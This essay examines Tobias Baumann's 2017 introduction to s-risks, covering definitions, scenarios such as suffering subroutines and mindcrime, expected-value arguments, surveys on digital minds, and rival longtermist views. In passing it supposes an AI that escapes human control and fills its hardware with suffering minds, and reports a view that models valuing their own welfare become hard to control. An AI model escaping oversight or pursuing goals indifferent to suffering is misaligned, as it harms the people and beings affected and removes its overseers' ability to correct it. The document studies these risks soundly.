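# Tobias Baumann's "S-risks: An introduction" and the case for giving priority to preventing astronomical suffering

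## What Baumann published in 2017 and what he means by an s-risk

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Most writing about long-run dangers to humanity deals with extinction, while writing about s-risks deals with futures in which intelligent life, or the machines it builds, carries on and produces an enormous amount of misery. Tobias Baumann is a researcher in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for the best ways to help others. In 2017 he explained the idea to newcomers in two short essays, *S-risks: An introduction* and *S-risk FAQ*. He argues that the probability of such outcomes is not negligible, and that people who want to help others as effectively as possible should consider making their prevention a top priority.

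### Where the essays came from

The concept predates *S-risks: An introduction*. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the case for it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and they credit Brian Tomasik, who was writing about "astronomical future suffering" in 2013, with essentially coining the term. The Center on Long-Term Risk, then called the Foundational Research Institute, studied how to reduce future suffering. It began in July 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. In June 2017 Max Daniel, who worked there, presented s-risks to a wider audience at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The centre publishes his talk as *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks*.

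Baumann posted the introduction on his own website on 15 August 2017, two months after the talk, and the FAQ followed on 13 September. When he cross-posted the FAQ to a discussion forum, he added that he was in close contact with the institute but that it neither employed nor paid him. The FAQ is easy to mistake for an official statement because the institute also carried it on its blog and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page still lists it among that year's outputs. Baumann later founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding, according to Sentientism's profile *Tobias Baumann*. That centre now hosts both essays.

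Baumann has revised both texts, although they still carry the line "First published in 2017". The introduction now links to pieces he wrote in 2018 and later. It also recommends surrogate goals (harmless extra goals for an AI, meant to draw threats away from what people really care about), which were the subject of an essay he published in February 2018. One cut is visible only because Baumann quotes the older wording in the FAQ, in a sentence about not needing a pessimistic view of "technological progress and the future trajectory of humanity". The introduction no longer includes the words "technological progress and". Its current wording is therefore weak evidence of what he wrote in August 2017.

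Baumann has since revised the FAQ, keeping the core of the argument but giving more space to human malice. In 2017 his further examples of s-risks were suffering subroutines, which are painful processes inside larger computations, and the spread of wild animal suffering to other planets. He has replaced the subroutines with a malevolent totalitarian dictator. To the answer about whether advanced technology will make the future good anyway, he has added that this hope does not apply to suffering caused by escalating conflict or malicious intent. In 2017 he told donors that the Foundational Research Institute was the only group with an explicit focus on s-risks, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making AI safe, probably helped indirectly. He now names his own centre and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and for indirect help he points to Animal Ethics and the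 Sentience Institute, which try to widen people's moral concern to all sentient beings.

### Two definitions

The most important revision is to the definition. The 2017 *S-risk FAQ* opened with a definition that Baumann took from Althaus and Gloor, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy still does. It defines s-risks as events that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This definition is absolute because it compares suffering with a fixed amount. The current FAQ opens with a relative definition, in which an s-risk is a risk of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and significance depends on how much suffering we should expect in the future. Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in August 2019, also uses the relative definition and restricts the comparison to suffering that people could do something about. The current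 FAQ still uses the absolute definition further down, where Baumann compares s-risks with existential risks.

The two definitions can classify the same risk differently. Suppose that all the suffering on Earth to date comes to one unit, and that the future suffering we should expect and could influence comes to a million. A catastrophe of a hundred units would then be an s-risk on the absolute definition but too small to count as one on the relative definition. If the future instead looks short or benign, so that we should expect only half a unit, a danger that accounts for a fifth of a unit would be an s-risk on the relative definition, even though it is much less than the suffering to date.

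The choice of definition affects the case for priority. If an s-risk is by definition a large part of the suffering we should expect, then anyone whose main aim is to reduce suffering has to care about s-risks, provided that something can be done about them. Part of the case is then true by definition. This doesn't follow from the absolute definition, because an event could involve far more suffering than all of history and still be too improbable to deserve attention. Baumann tries to show in the introduction that s-risks are not that improbable, which suggests that his argument needs the absolute definition. He seems to have stayed close to it, since Rozas (2023), in a review of the book Baumann published in 2022, reports a definition in terms of astronomical amounts of total suffering "on an unprecedented scale".

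Baumann uses factory farming as his model for an s-risk. Most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer, but they want cheap and tasty food. The cheapest way to produce it happens to involve miserable conditions, and the animals have no say. Baumann concludes that technological capacity plus indifference is already enough to cause suffering on a vast scale, without malice. A future industry that worked the same way with far more victims would be an s-risk.

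Factory farming itself is not an s-risk, only because it is too small. In a footnote to *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Baumann explains that an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by "several orders of magnitude", or a factor of a thousand or more. He is now comparing s-risks with current suffering rather than with all past suffering. In a footnote to *S-risks: An introduction*, he cautions that the scope of s-risks is "not necessarily many orders of magnitude larger" than that of present-day suffering. The two footnotes are in slight tension, and are compatible only if "several" means fewer than "many".

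Any such threshold has drawbacks. A catastrophe a thousand times as bad as today's suffering and one a trillion times as bad both count as s-risks, although they differ far more from each other than the milder one does from factory farming. A disaster just below the threshold does not count. For someone who wants to reduce suffering, its amount and probability are what matter, and "s-risk" is a rough term for the upper end of the scale.

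The word "suffering" also covers a range of intensities. In his Boston talk, Daniel addressed this with two dimensions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: the scope of a risk, meaning how many individuals it affects, and its severity, meaning how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but has a tiny scope. A lifetime of torture is arguably more severe, and Daniel suggested that the life of a hen in a battery cage is too. Many people think such a life is so bad that it would be better not to bring the hen into existence. On his account, s-risks are about as severe as factory farming but have a much larger scope.

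### Is every s-risk an existential risk?

Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks", and Baumann discusses in the FAQ whether they are existential risks at all. The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk, or x-risk, threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risks are only one kind of existential risk, although Althaus and Gloor complain that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

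Baumann sets the concepts against each other in a table with one example in each cell:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

An AI that escapes human control could end humanity's prospects and also fill its hardware with suffering minds, so it is both an existential risk and an s-risk. In an empty universe, humanity's potential is lost, but nobody is left to suffer. A utopian future is neither kind of disaster. The contentious case is suffering subroutines, where civilisation flourishes by most people's standards but some of the computations that keep it running are in pain.

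Baumann gives two answers to whether every s-risk is also an existential risk, and does not choose between them. On one view, some s-risks are not existential risks. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals, into which some event brings 10^25 unhappy ones. Because the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, it is hard to say that this civilisation has fallen drastically short of its potential, even though it contains suffering on an astronomical scale.

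On the other view, what counts as "potential" depends on one's values. For someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering, the civilisation has failed, and every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. Daniel started from this view in his talk and introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. In a passage he revised in June 2019, he concedes the other reading. He imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, and observes that one can call this humanity's full potential only if one thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering.

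So the disagreement is about ethics, which the vague word "potential" partly hides. Two people could agree on every fact about the future with 10^35 happy beings and still place it in different cells. The contrast between s-risks and extinction risks is sharper, because whether humanity has died out does not depend on anybody's values. Baumann has since become less inclined to oppose x-risks and s-risks. In a question-and-answer session in 2020, he said that "x-risk vs s-risk" was perhaps a false dichotomy, since there are far more ways to improve the long-term future than the pairing suggests.

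### How an s-risk might happen

In the 2018 typology, which he updated in 2022, Baumann sorts s-risks by how they arise. Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other goal, agential s-risks arise when somebody intends harm, and natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. He offers his examples as informed guesses and says that together they might make up only a small fraction of all s-risks, just as a medieval scholar asked about future weapons would not have come up with the atomic bomb.

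Most of the incidental scenarios depend on artificial sentience, the capacity of a machine or program to have experiences. Baumann thinks this is at least plausible in principle, and illustrates why with a thought experiment in which someone replaces the neurons of a living brain one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If the brain is no longer sentient at the end, which replacement ended its sentience? Baumann admits that this does not settle the matter, but thinks moral concern requires only that we cannot rule out artificial sentience.

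In the scenario closest to factory farming, some artificial systems become complex enough to feel, and their advantages over biological workers make it profitable to create them in very large numbers. Their minds are alien to ours, which makes empathy difficult, and nobody has a reliable test for sentience in a system so unlike a brain. Pain may even be useful to the people who build them, since animals evolved to learn from pain and designers might likewise find that machines learn faster from negative signals. None of this requires anyone to be cruel. Daniel adds that the first sentient machines may be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone in language that something is wrong.

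"Mindcrime" is Bostrom's word for harm that takes place inside an AI's own thinking. A superintelligent AI might simulate people to understand human psychology or to predict what people will do in a conflict. If the simulations are complex enough, the simulated people are sentient, and the AI has reason to run a great many simulations, including ones in which terrible things happen. Suffering subroutines are less like persons. They are useful algorithms within a larger computation that happen to resemble the parts of our brains that produce pain. Daniel gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which creates "worker" subprograms that learn from suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Althaus and Gloor argue that since such an AI gives no weight to suffering, it would accept any amount of it for the slightest gain.

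Baumann counts two further cases as incidental. People might use simulated worlds for violent entertainment, much like today's video games but with victims who can suffer. Settlers who make other planets habitable might also bring ecosystems, along with the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth. Because this second scenario does not require artificial minds, he uses it in the FAQ to show that the concept of an s-risk does not depend on AI.

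Agential s-risks are easier to imagine because they have historical precedents. Some people enjoy inflicting pain, and technology could let a few sadists do far more harm. Hatred between groups and the desire for revenge have also led people to hurt others as much as they could. Baumann singles out malevolent people in power as a key aggravating factor, citing Hitler and Stalin. A similar dictator with much more advanced technology could do even more harm.

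Threats are a less clear example of agential s-risks. In an escalating conflict, one side might threaten to bring about whatever the other most wants to prevent, which for a compassionate opponent could be the suffering of third parties. If the opponent does not yield, the threatener may carry out the threat. Baumann classes this harm as agential because it is deliberate, but the threatener may take no pleasure in it and would have preferred to get its way without it. Daniel opened his talk with a small-scale example of such coercion from the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants a digital copy of a woman to work as a household servant. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time, so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while a few seconds pass for him. He does this to make her comply, not because he values her suffering. Because of cases like this,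 Daniel treats conflict as a separate route to s-risks, alongside accident and evil intent.

Baumann worries least about natural s-risks. Wild animal suffering might already be common on many planets, or might spread through the cosmos on its own, but he sees little evidence for either possibility. Nobody has observed life elsewhere, and he knows of no reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He concedes that "risk" is an odd word for suffering that already exists, and says the risk in that case is that we fail to do what we could to reduce it.

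## Baumann's argument that s-risks deserve priority

Baumann's argument begins with impartiality about time. Suffering a thousand years from now is as bad as suffering today, so people who want to help others effectively have to compare the two. In *S-risks: An introduction*, Baumann makes the comparison in roughly five steps:

1. The probability that some s-risk comes about is not negligible.
2. An s-risk would involve far more suffering than present-day sources such as factory farming.
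3. The expected value of a risk is its size multiplied by its probability, so the expected suffering from s-risks plausibly exceeds present-day suffering.
4. Few people work on preventing s-risks.
5. The easiest useful work is therefore probably still undone, and an extra person or donation may achieve unusually much.

Baumann doesn't put a number on the size in step 2. If an s-risk were, say, a thousand times as bad as present-day suffering, any probability above one in a thousand would be enough for step 3. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 1, for which he gives three reasons. First, s-risks are "disjunctive", meaning they could come about in many unrelated ways, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Second, the assumptions behind them are plausible: technology will keep advancing until people can settle space, it will make suffering easier to create on a huge scale, and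 those in power may not care enough about weaker beings. Third, factory farming is a precedent.

The three assumptions support Baumann's argument less than they seem to, because all of them have to be true. If they were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of all three being true would be 12.5%. That is far from negligible, but much lower than "plausible" suggests. Baumann also concedes in a footnote that advanced technology makes everything easier, so the second assumption supports his argument only if someone has a motive to use technology harmfully, or too little motive to avoid the harm.

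### Is this Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In a modern parody called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises to bring back an infinite sum tomorrow. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but any nonzero chance that the promise is true makes the expected gain infinite. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed, and a case for prioritizing s-risks that rested on multiplying a minuscule probability by astronomical stakes would deserve the same suspicion.

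Baumann accepts that such reasoning is dubious, but replies that the comparison fails because the probability of an s-risk isn't minuscule. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, an unsigned essay from around the turn of 2026, restates this reply at greater length. One defence against the mugger is to ignore extremely small probabilities. The essay admits that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, is somewhat arbitrary, but places s-risks above any sensible one, for much the same reasons as Baumann. It puts more stress on population, arguing that in a civilisation spread over many planets, a disaster that affected only a tiny fraction of the inhabitants could still be astronomical. Neither Baumann nor the essay gives a figure for the probability of an s-risk.

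An s-risk may not need to be very likely to deserve attention. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. By that standard, it is ordinary to worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an s-risk.

But Baumann's reply addresses only how likely s-risks are, not how likely one's own effort is to make any difference. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger no longer needs magic powers. He relies on research about existential risk and on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action, such as buying him a pint, will affect humanity's long-term future. Catastrophe is a realistic prospect in this version, but the link between the pint and the catastrophe is far-fetched.

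Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an s-risk is 2% and that a thousand people working for their whole careers could cut it by a tenth. Each person would then reduce the chance by two in a million, which is about the size of risk that people insure against. If the thousand could cut the risk by only a millionth, each would reduce it by two in a hundred billion, a probability tiny enough to resemble those in Pascal's mugging. So answering the charge of Pascalian reasoning requires some view of how much the work would reduce the risk.

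Baumann has become more guarded on this point. In 2020, he wrote in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascalian reasoning. Sentientism's notes on a 2023 interview with him describe the aim as "taking speculative scenarios sufficiently seriously but not getting too crazy over it".

### How much do the many routes add?

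*Non-Negligible* describes the routes to astronomical suffering as independent. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, it argues, that would do nothing about industrialised animal exploitation or authoritarian control. How much this helps depends on how independent the routes really are. The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show the size of the effect:

| Assumption about ten routes | Chance of at least one s-risk |
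|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance, independently of the others | 9.6% |
| As above, but all ten also need one shared condition with a probability of 30% | 2.9% |
| Each has a 1% chance, and all stand or fall together | 1% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.99^10, and the second is 30% of it. Real routes to astronomical suffering share conditions. Civilisation has to survive, and Baumann cites a Global Priorities Project estimate of a 19% chance of extinction or collapse, though he thinks this is too high. Most of the largest scenarios require people or their machines to settle space, although he notes that even a future confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings. Nearly all scenarios also require continued indifference. Even if a sadist causes the suffering, everyone else must be unable or unwilling to stop it.

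The middle row assumes that the 1% for each route leaves out the shared condition, so that each route has only a 0.3% chance. If the 1% already includes the condition, the total is about 8.6%, only slightly less than with full independence. A shared condition greatly lowers the total when the condition is improbable, because the total can never exceed the condition's probability. Ten routes can also raise the probability at most tenfold, so ten routes at one in a billion each still give only one in a hundred million. The argument therefore works only if some of the individual routes are reasonably likely.

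Independence doesn't matter for step 3, though. As long as the harms add up, the expected suffering is the sum of each route's probability times the size of its harm, whether the disasters happen separately or together. The "many routes" argument helps to show that the probability of an s-risk exceeds a threshold, so someone willing to multiply any probability by any stake doesn't need it.

### Could machines suffer, and would people care?

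There is now much better evidence on what people think about two of the assumptions: that machines could suffer, and that people might not care if they did.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought there was a 90% chance that such "digital minds" are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will be created by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. If the first one is created by 2040, the median estimate was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

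Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, largely avoided that problem by emailing a random selection of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, without revealing the topic. In that survey, from May 2024, the 582 participants gave a median probability that AI systems had subjective experience of 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. A representative sample of 825 American adults gave 60% for 2100. Only about 6% of the researchers who received the email responded, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness. But according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), two thirds of consciousness researchers in another survey also thought that machines could become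 sentient, while only 3.4% of philosophers thought that current systems are.

None of this is evidence about how consciousness works, and the dispute is unresolved. *Artificial Persons* (2026) counts Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, among the sceptics, who deny that systems built like today's are sentient or likely to become so. It also cites Dung (2026), who argues that AI suffering is a serious near-term risk. Even if the sceptics are right about today's designs, that would not settle whether other machines could be sentient. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle.

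A machine with experiences would not necessarily suffer, either. Most of the respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected the overall welfare of digital minds to be neutral or positive ten years after the first one, and 20% expected it to be negative. This is more reassuring for people who weigh happiness against suffering than for Baumann, because a positive total can still include an enormous amount of suffering.

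As for whether people would care, Dreksler and colleagues asked the public if society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For AI systems with subjective experience, 43% agreed and 32% disagreed. Agreement was 49% for business corporations and 91% for animals. Factory farming continues despite this near-universal agreement about animals, so the 43% for AI systems should not be reassuring. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the public to badly underestimate how much digital minds can be benefited or harmed.

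People might instead refuse to create such minds at all. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports a survey of 3,500 Americans, conducted by Anthis and colleagues between 2021 and 2023, in which 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support, with 31% of the public in favour of a government ban and 41% against. The size of the gap suggests that few people have settled views.

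Companies have begun to take limited action. On 8 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) that the ban covers only extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Baumann could not have pointed to this much concern in 2017. But the ban deals with cruelty by users, so it would not help if training or routine work were painful for a model. That scenario is the closest to factory farming, because the suffering would occur without anyone being cruel. Anthropic also assesses its models' welfare, which comes closer to addressing that problem.

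Suleyman thinks this concern is a mistake, and had already called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" in 2025. TechSpot (2026), in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, reports his argument that models will become very hard to control if they are trained to treat their own welfare as important. If he is right, caring about machines can harm humans, so people may have a reason besides thrift to ignore machine suffering. That makes Baumann's assumption of indifference more plausible.

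### The argument as three premises

The 2017 argument leaves a gap. It compares s-risks with present-day suffering, but somebody who wants to reduce future suffering could also work on futures that are merely bad. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann closes the gap by breaking the case into three premises:

- **Longtermism:** We should focus on improving the long-term future rather than on helping those alive now or soon.
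- **Suffering focus:** We should give priority to avoiding severe suffering over other long-term goals, such as a flourishing future for humanity.
- **Worst-case focus:** The most effective way to reduce expected future suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes.

Baumann treats all three premises as matters of degree. People can accept the focus on suffering for ethical or factual reasons. Someone who gives suffering no special weight could still accept it after concluding that the future is likely to go badly, or that suffering is easier to reduce than happiness is to create. Many people reject one or both of the first two premises. The third is a question about probabilities that arises even for people who accept the other two.

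Baumann explains the worst-case focus with three possible futures. The first contains no severe suffering. The second contains about as much as today, with factory farms or their equivalents still running and wild animals still without help. In the third, an s-risk has come about. The worst-case focus is the claim that the difference between the second and third futures is so much larger than the difference between the first and second that preventing the third matters most, even though it is less likely.

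Suppose the second future contains one unit of suffering and the third a thousand. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the third future to the second then prevents 9.99 units in expectation, while shifting one point from the second to the first prevents 0.01. A campaign for a future without suffering would have to shift 999 times as much probability to prevent as much suffering. Baumann suspects that intuition misleads people here, because going from ten units to none feels like more of an achievement than going from 100 to 90. But the model has only three futures, and much of the expected suffering might lie in futures whose severity is between that of the second and the third.

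### How much suffering lies in the worst futures?

Baumann takes up that possibility in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, which he had published by November 2020. He considers all possible futures, ranked by how much suffering they contain and weighted by probability, and asks what share of the expected suffering comes from the worst 1%. He proposes several tests of whether extreme outcomes dominate, and admits that the thresholds are arbitrary. One test is whether the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of expected suffering, and another is whether the worst 5% account for more than 80%.

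A third test uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and approaches 1 if nearly all suffering occurs in a tiny fraction of futures. Baumann suggests 0.75 as the threshold. For comparison, he puts the coefficient for global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

Numerical estimates require an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Baumann finds it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what values they hold. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent factors tend towards a bell curve, so the amount of suffering would follow a log-normal distribution. How unequal this distribution is depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the bell curve. Its Gini coefficient is G = erf(σ/2),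 where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as σ increases.

The same assumption gives the share of expected suffering that falls in the worst 1% of futures. Weighting each future by its suffering shifts the bell curve up by σ standard deviations. The worst 1% of futures begin 2.326 standard deviations above the middle, so their share is Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For the worst 5%, 1.645 replaces 2.326.

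| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of worst 1% | Share of worst 5% | Threshold of worst 1%, relative to the median future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% | 10 times as bad |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% | 105 times as bad |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% | about 1,070 times as bad |

Extreme outcomes fail every test at σ = 1 and pass every test at σ = 3. At σ = 2 the results are mixed, since the Gini coefficient is well over 0.75 but the worst 1% of outcomes account for much less than half of the suffering. Whether worst cases "dominate" can therefore depend on which of Baumann's definitions one uses.

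He doesn't estimate σ, but he doubts that the amounts of suffering expected in different states of the world span more than about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. He offers this as a reason for moderation, but it is a weak one on the log-normal model. If the 1st and 99th percentiles differ by a factor of a million, σ is about 3 and the worst 1% of futures account for three quarters of the expected suffering. If they differ by only a factor of a thousand, σ is about 1.5 and the worst 1% account for a fifth. Nobody has data that would decide between these figures.

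Baumann relies more on analogies. Deaths in war have a heavy tail, so it makes sense to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. The police spend a good part of their resources, but far from all, on the worst crimes. Factory farming is less clearly the dominant source of suffering today if we also count industrial fishing and insect farming. He also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He adds that even if the worst futures contain most of the suffering, there may be little anyone can do about them.

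In a reply from 25 November 2020, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* accepts for the sake of argument that the distribution is very unequal. Its best example is the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English texts in which 135 words make up half of the running text. Those words are only 0.27% of the vocabulary, but preventing 135 different sources of suffering would still be a broad task. The worst 1% of futures could be just as varied. Research or movement building that helps a little against many of them might then prevent more suffering than a project aimed at the single scenario that looks worst, especially since another scenario may turn out to be worse.

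In 2020, Baumann concluded that each of the three premises is "plausible, but not unassailable". He accepted moderate versions and rejected the strong ones, so he gave s-risks moderate priority. He thought further work on s-risks was valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

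## Why others put different aims first

Many people accept the first of Baumann's three premises, that the long-term future matters most, but don't give s-risks top priority. Often they have put humanity's survival first. If future lives will mostly be good, and there could be astronomically many of them, extinction would be worse than almost any other disaster. The good in a flourishing civilisation could also outweigh much suffering within it.

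### The case for survival first

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it. They add up welfare across all individuals, and count creating a happy being as good and creating a miserable one as bad. They expect nearly all future beings to live after our descendants have settled space, so futures with space settlement dominate the sum.

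Projecting today's world onto other planets doesn't clearly show whether total welfare there would be positive or negative. In one such model, which includes farmed and wild animals, the total is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals much more weight relative to humans.

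Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on motives. They argue that a civilisation that can settle space can shape it largely as it likes. Its preferences might match what we would want after careful reflection, concern things we find neutral, or be the exact opposite of ours. The last is unlikely, because very few possible preferences are the exact opposite of ours, and people today wish others well far more often than they wish them harm. Future agents are therefore likely to devote far more resources to creating happy minds than to creating tormented ones. A mind designed for bliss would also contain much more welfare per unit of resources than a mind designed for work, so even a small share of resources spent on happy minds could outweigh a lot of harm done through carelessness.

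They also give pessimists other reasons to support work against extinction. If humans die out, another species, aliens or an AI that humans built may settle space instead, probably with values further from ours. Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Work against extinction also helps to prevent lesser catastrophes, which could leave the survivors with worse values. They roughly estimate that this long-term benefit is about half as large as that of preventing extinction itself. Even on the most sceptical combination of moral views they can construct, they find targeted work against extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral", not harmful.

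People who put different aims first make little use of one popular argument, that we should keep humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. The descendants most likely to cause enormous suffering are indifferent or malicious, and would not decide wisely. In a model where the value of the future plausibly lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of deciding later is worth only 0.07.

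A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who is also a longtermist, disputes both the ethics and the forecast. The ethical objection is based on what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the "very repugnant conclusion". If welfare simply adds up, a world of very happy people is worse than a world with an even larger number of people in misery, as long as the second world also has a vast enough population whose lives are barely worth living. The critic finds this unacceptable and concludes that a utopia in one place may not justify horrors in another.

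The critic's doubts about the forecast don't all depend on giving suffering extra weight. Many longtermists think a good life needs many ingredients at once, whereas intense pain is bad by itself. If they are right, a future that falls short of the ideal could contain little of what they value and a lot of what they consider bad. The critic is also unsure that the prospect of rival settlers strengthens the case for human survival. Someone who thinks human settlement of space would be bad, and that there is a 10% chance others would take our place, should prefer human survival only if the others would be more than ten times as bad. In estimating how much suffering our descendants would relieve elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that they will spend forty times as much on good ends as on opposite ones. The critic thinks ten to one is the most anyone should assume, and at that ratio our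 descendants would cause more suffering than they relieve.

These arguments do not support hastening extinction. The critic warns that trying to do so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, be uncooperative toward people with other values, and perhaps make other catastrophes more likely. The critic recommends working to improve the quality of the future without trying to change the probability of extinction.

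The argument from motives is fairly convincing about deliberate cruelty but weaker about incidental s-risks, which require no cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such harm may happen, but mainly expect happiness to exceed it. Whether that is enough depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering.

### Multiplying two ratios

Baumann's FAQ has a framework for this question, which he credits to David Althaus, based on two ratios. The first, the moral trade ratio N, is how many units of happiness would make up for one unit of suffering. The second, E, is a forecast of how many units of suffering the future will contain for each unit of happiness. If H is the expected happiness, the future is worth H × (1 − N × E). It is good on balance if N × E is below 1 and bad if it is above 1.

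Suppose two people both expect one unit of suffering for every hundred units of happiness, so that E is 0.01. If the first uses a trade ratio of 10, the product is 0.1 and she judges the future good. If the second uses a trade ratio of 1,000, the product is 10 and he judges it bad. The tipping point is a trade ratio of 100. The two can therefore agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether it is worth having. Baumann acknowledges, however, that it is unclear how to measure happiness and suffering on a common scale.

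Total suffering can also grow while the ratio falls. If E drops to a tenth of its present level while the amount of happiness grows a millionfold, there will be a hundred thousand times as much suffering as now. Baumann makes this point in the FAQ in response to people who expect technology and basic human decency to solve the problem.

In a footnote to his 2020 essay on the three premises, Baumann objects that asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains makes preventing extinction look like the default. He argues that we should instead compare how much suffering one can prevent with some extra money or effort to how much happiness one can create with it.

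The formula shows why the overall balance doesn't settle priorities. Let p be the product of the two ratios and r the chance of extinction. Removing all extinction risk would gain r × H × (1 − p). Removing all suffering from the futures in which humanity survives, without losing any happiness, would gain (1 − r) × H × p. The two gains are equal when p = r. So someone who sets p at 0.1 thinks the future is good on balance, but ending suffering would still gain more than ending extinction risk if the chance of extinction is below 10%. Nobody can eliminate either completely, and one may be much easier to reduce than the other.

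In *AMA*, an "ask me anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baumann (2020) guessed that disagreement over whether to prioritise s-risks is more moral than factual, because opinions about the facts are closer together. He thought that someone who shared his factual beliefs but had the values of Will MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent longtermist, would probably not consider s-risks a top priority, though still worth some concern. Jonas Vollmer, who also took part, attributed the disagreement mostly to values too. Most suffering-focused effective altruists Vollmer knew accepted that there was a small chance of a future highly optimised for happiness, and that on many moral views this chance dominates the expected value of the future.

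This large concession means that Baumann's case from probability and scale is not enough to make s-risks a top priority for someone who thinks happiness can readily outweigh suffering. His allies can still challenge that person's values. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* faults MacAskill's book for never addressing whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, and for covering the "Asymmetry" too briefly. The Asymmetry is roughly the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not in itself good. Baumann thinks that accepting it, together with longtermism, could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks.

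### Seven billion tortured people against a vast number of pinpricks

Views that give priority to suffering have their own repugnant conclusions. In 2017 comments on the FAQ, one reader asked why we should minimise total rather than average suffering. Another replied that if everyone in the world were being tortured, adding people whose torture was slightly milder would lower the average but surely make things worse.

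The same commenter then objected to judging worlds only by their total suffering, using an argument credited to Carl Shulman. In one world, seven billion people suffer horrendous torture. In another, TREE(4) people (a finite number far too large to write out) enjoy lifelong bliss, except that each suffers a single pinprick. Nearly everyone would choose the blissful world, but someone who counts only total suffering must prefer the world of torture, because enough pinpricks add up to more than any fixed amount of torture. That person must also prefer an empty world to both.

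One response is to deny that pinpricks add up to torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* responds this way to a similar case from a critic of negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts. On many "lexical" versions of that view, torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, so the blissful world is better than the world of torture. But this answers only half of the objection, because if happiness counts for nothing, an empty world is still better than the blissful one with its pinpricks.

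Baumann says that prioritizing s-risks doesn't require such an extreme view. When Sebastian Schwiecker asked him about a poll in which he had said that no amount of happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava, Baumann replied that a finite but fairly high trade ratio between happiness and suffering can be enough. The poll was about what he would accept for himself, and he might have answered differently about a single minute in the lava. He added that many people object to making one person suffer for another's pleasure, which is a different question from what someone would accept for their own benefit.

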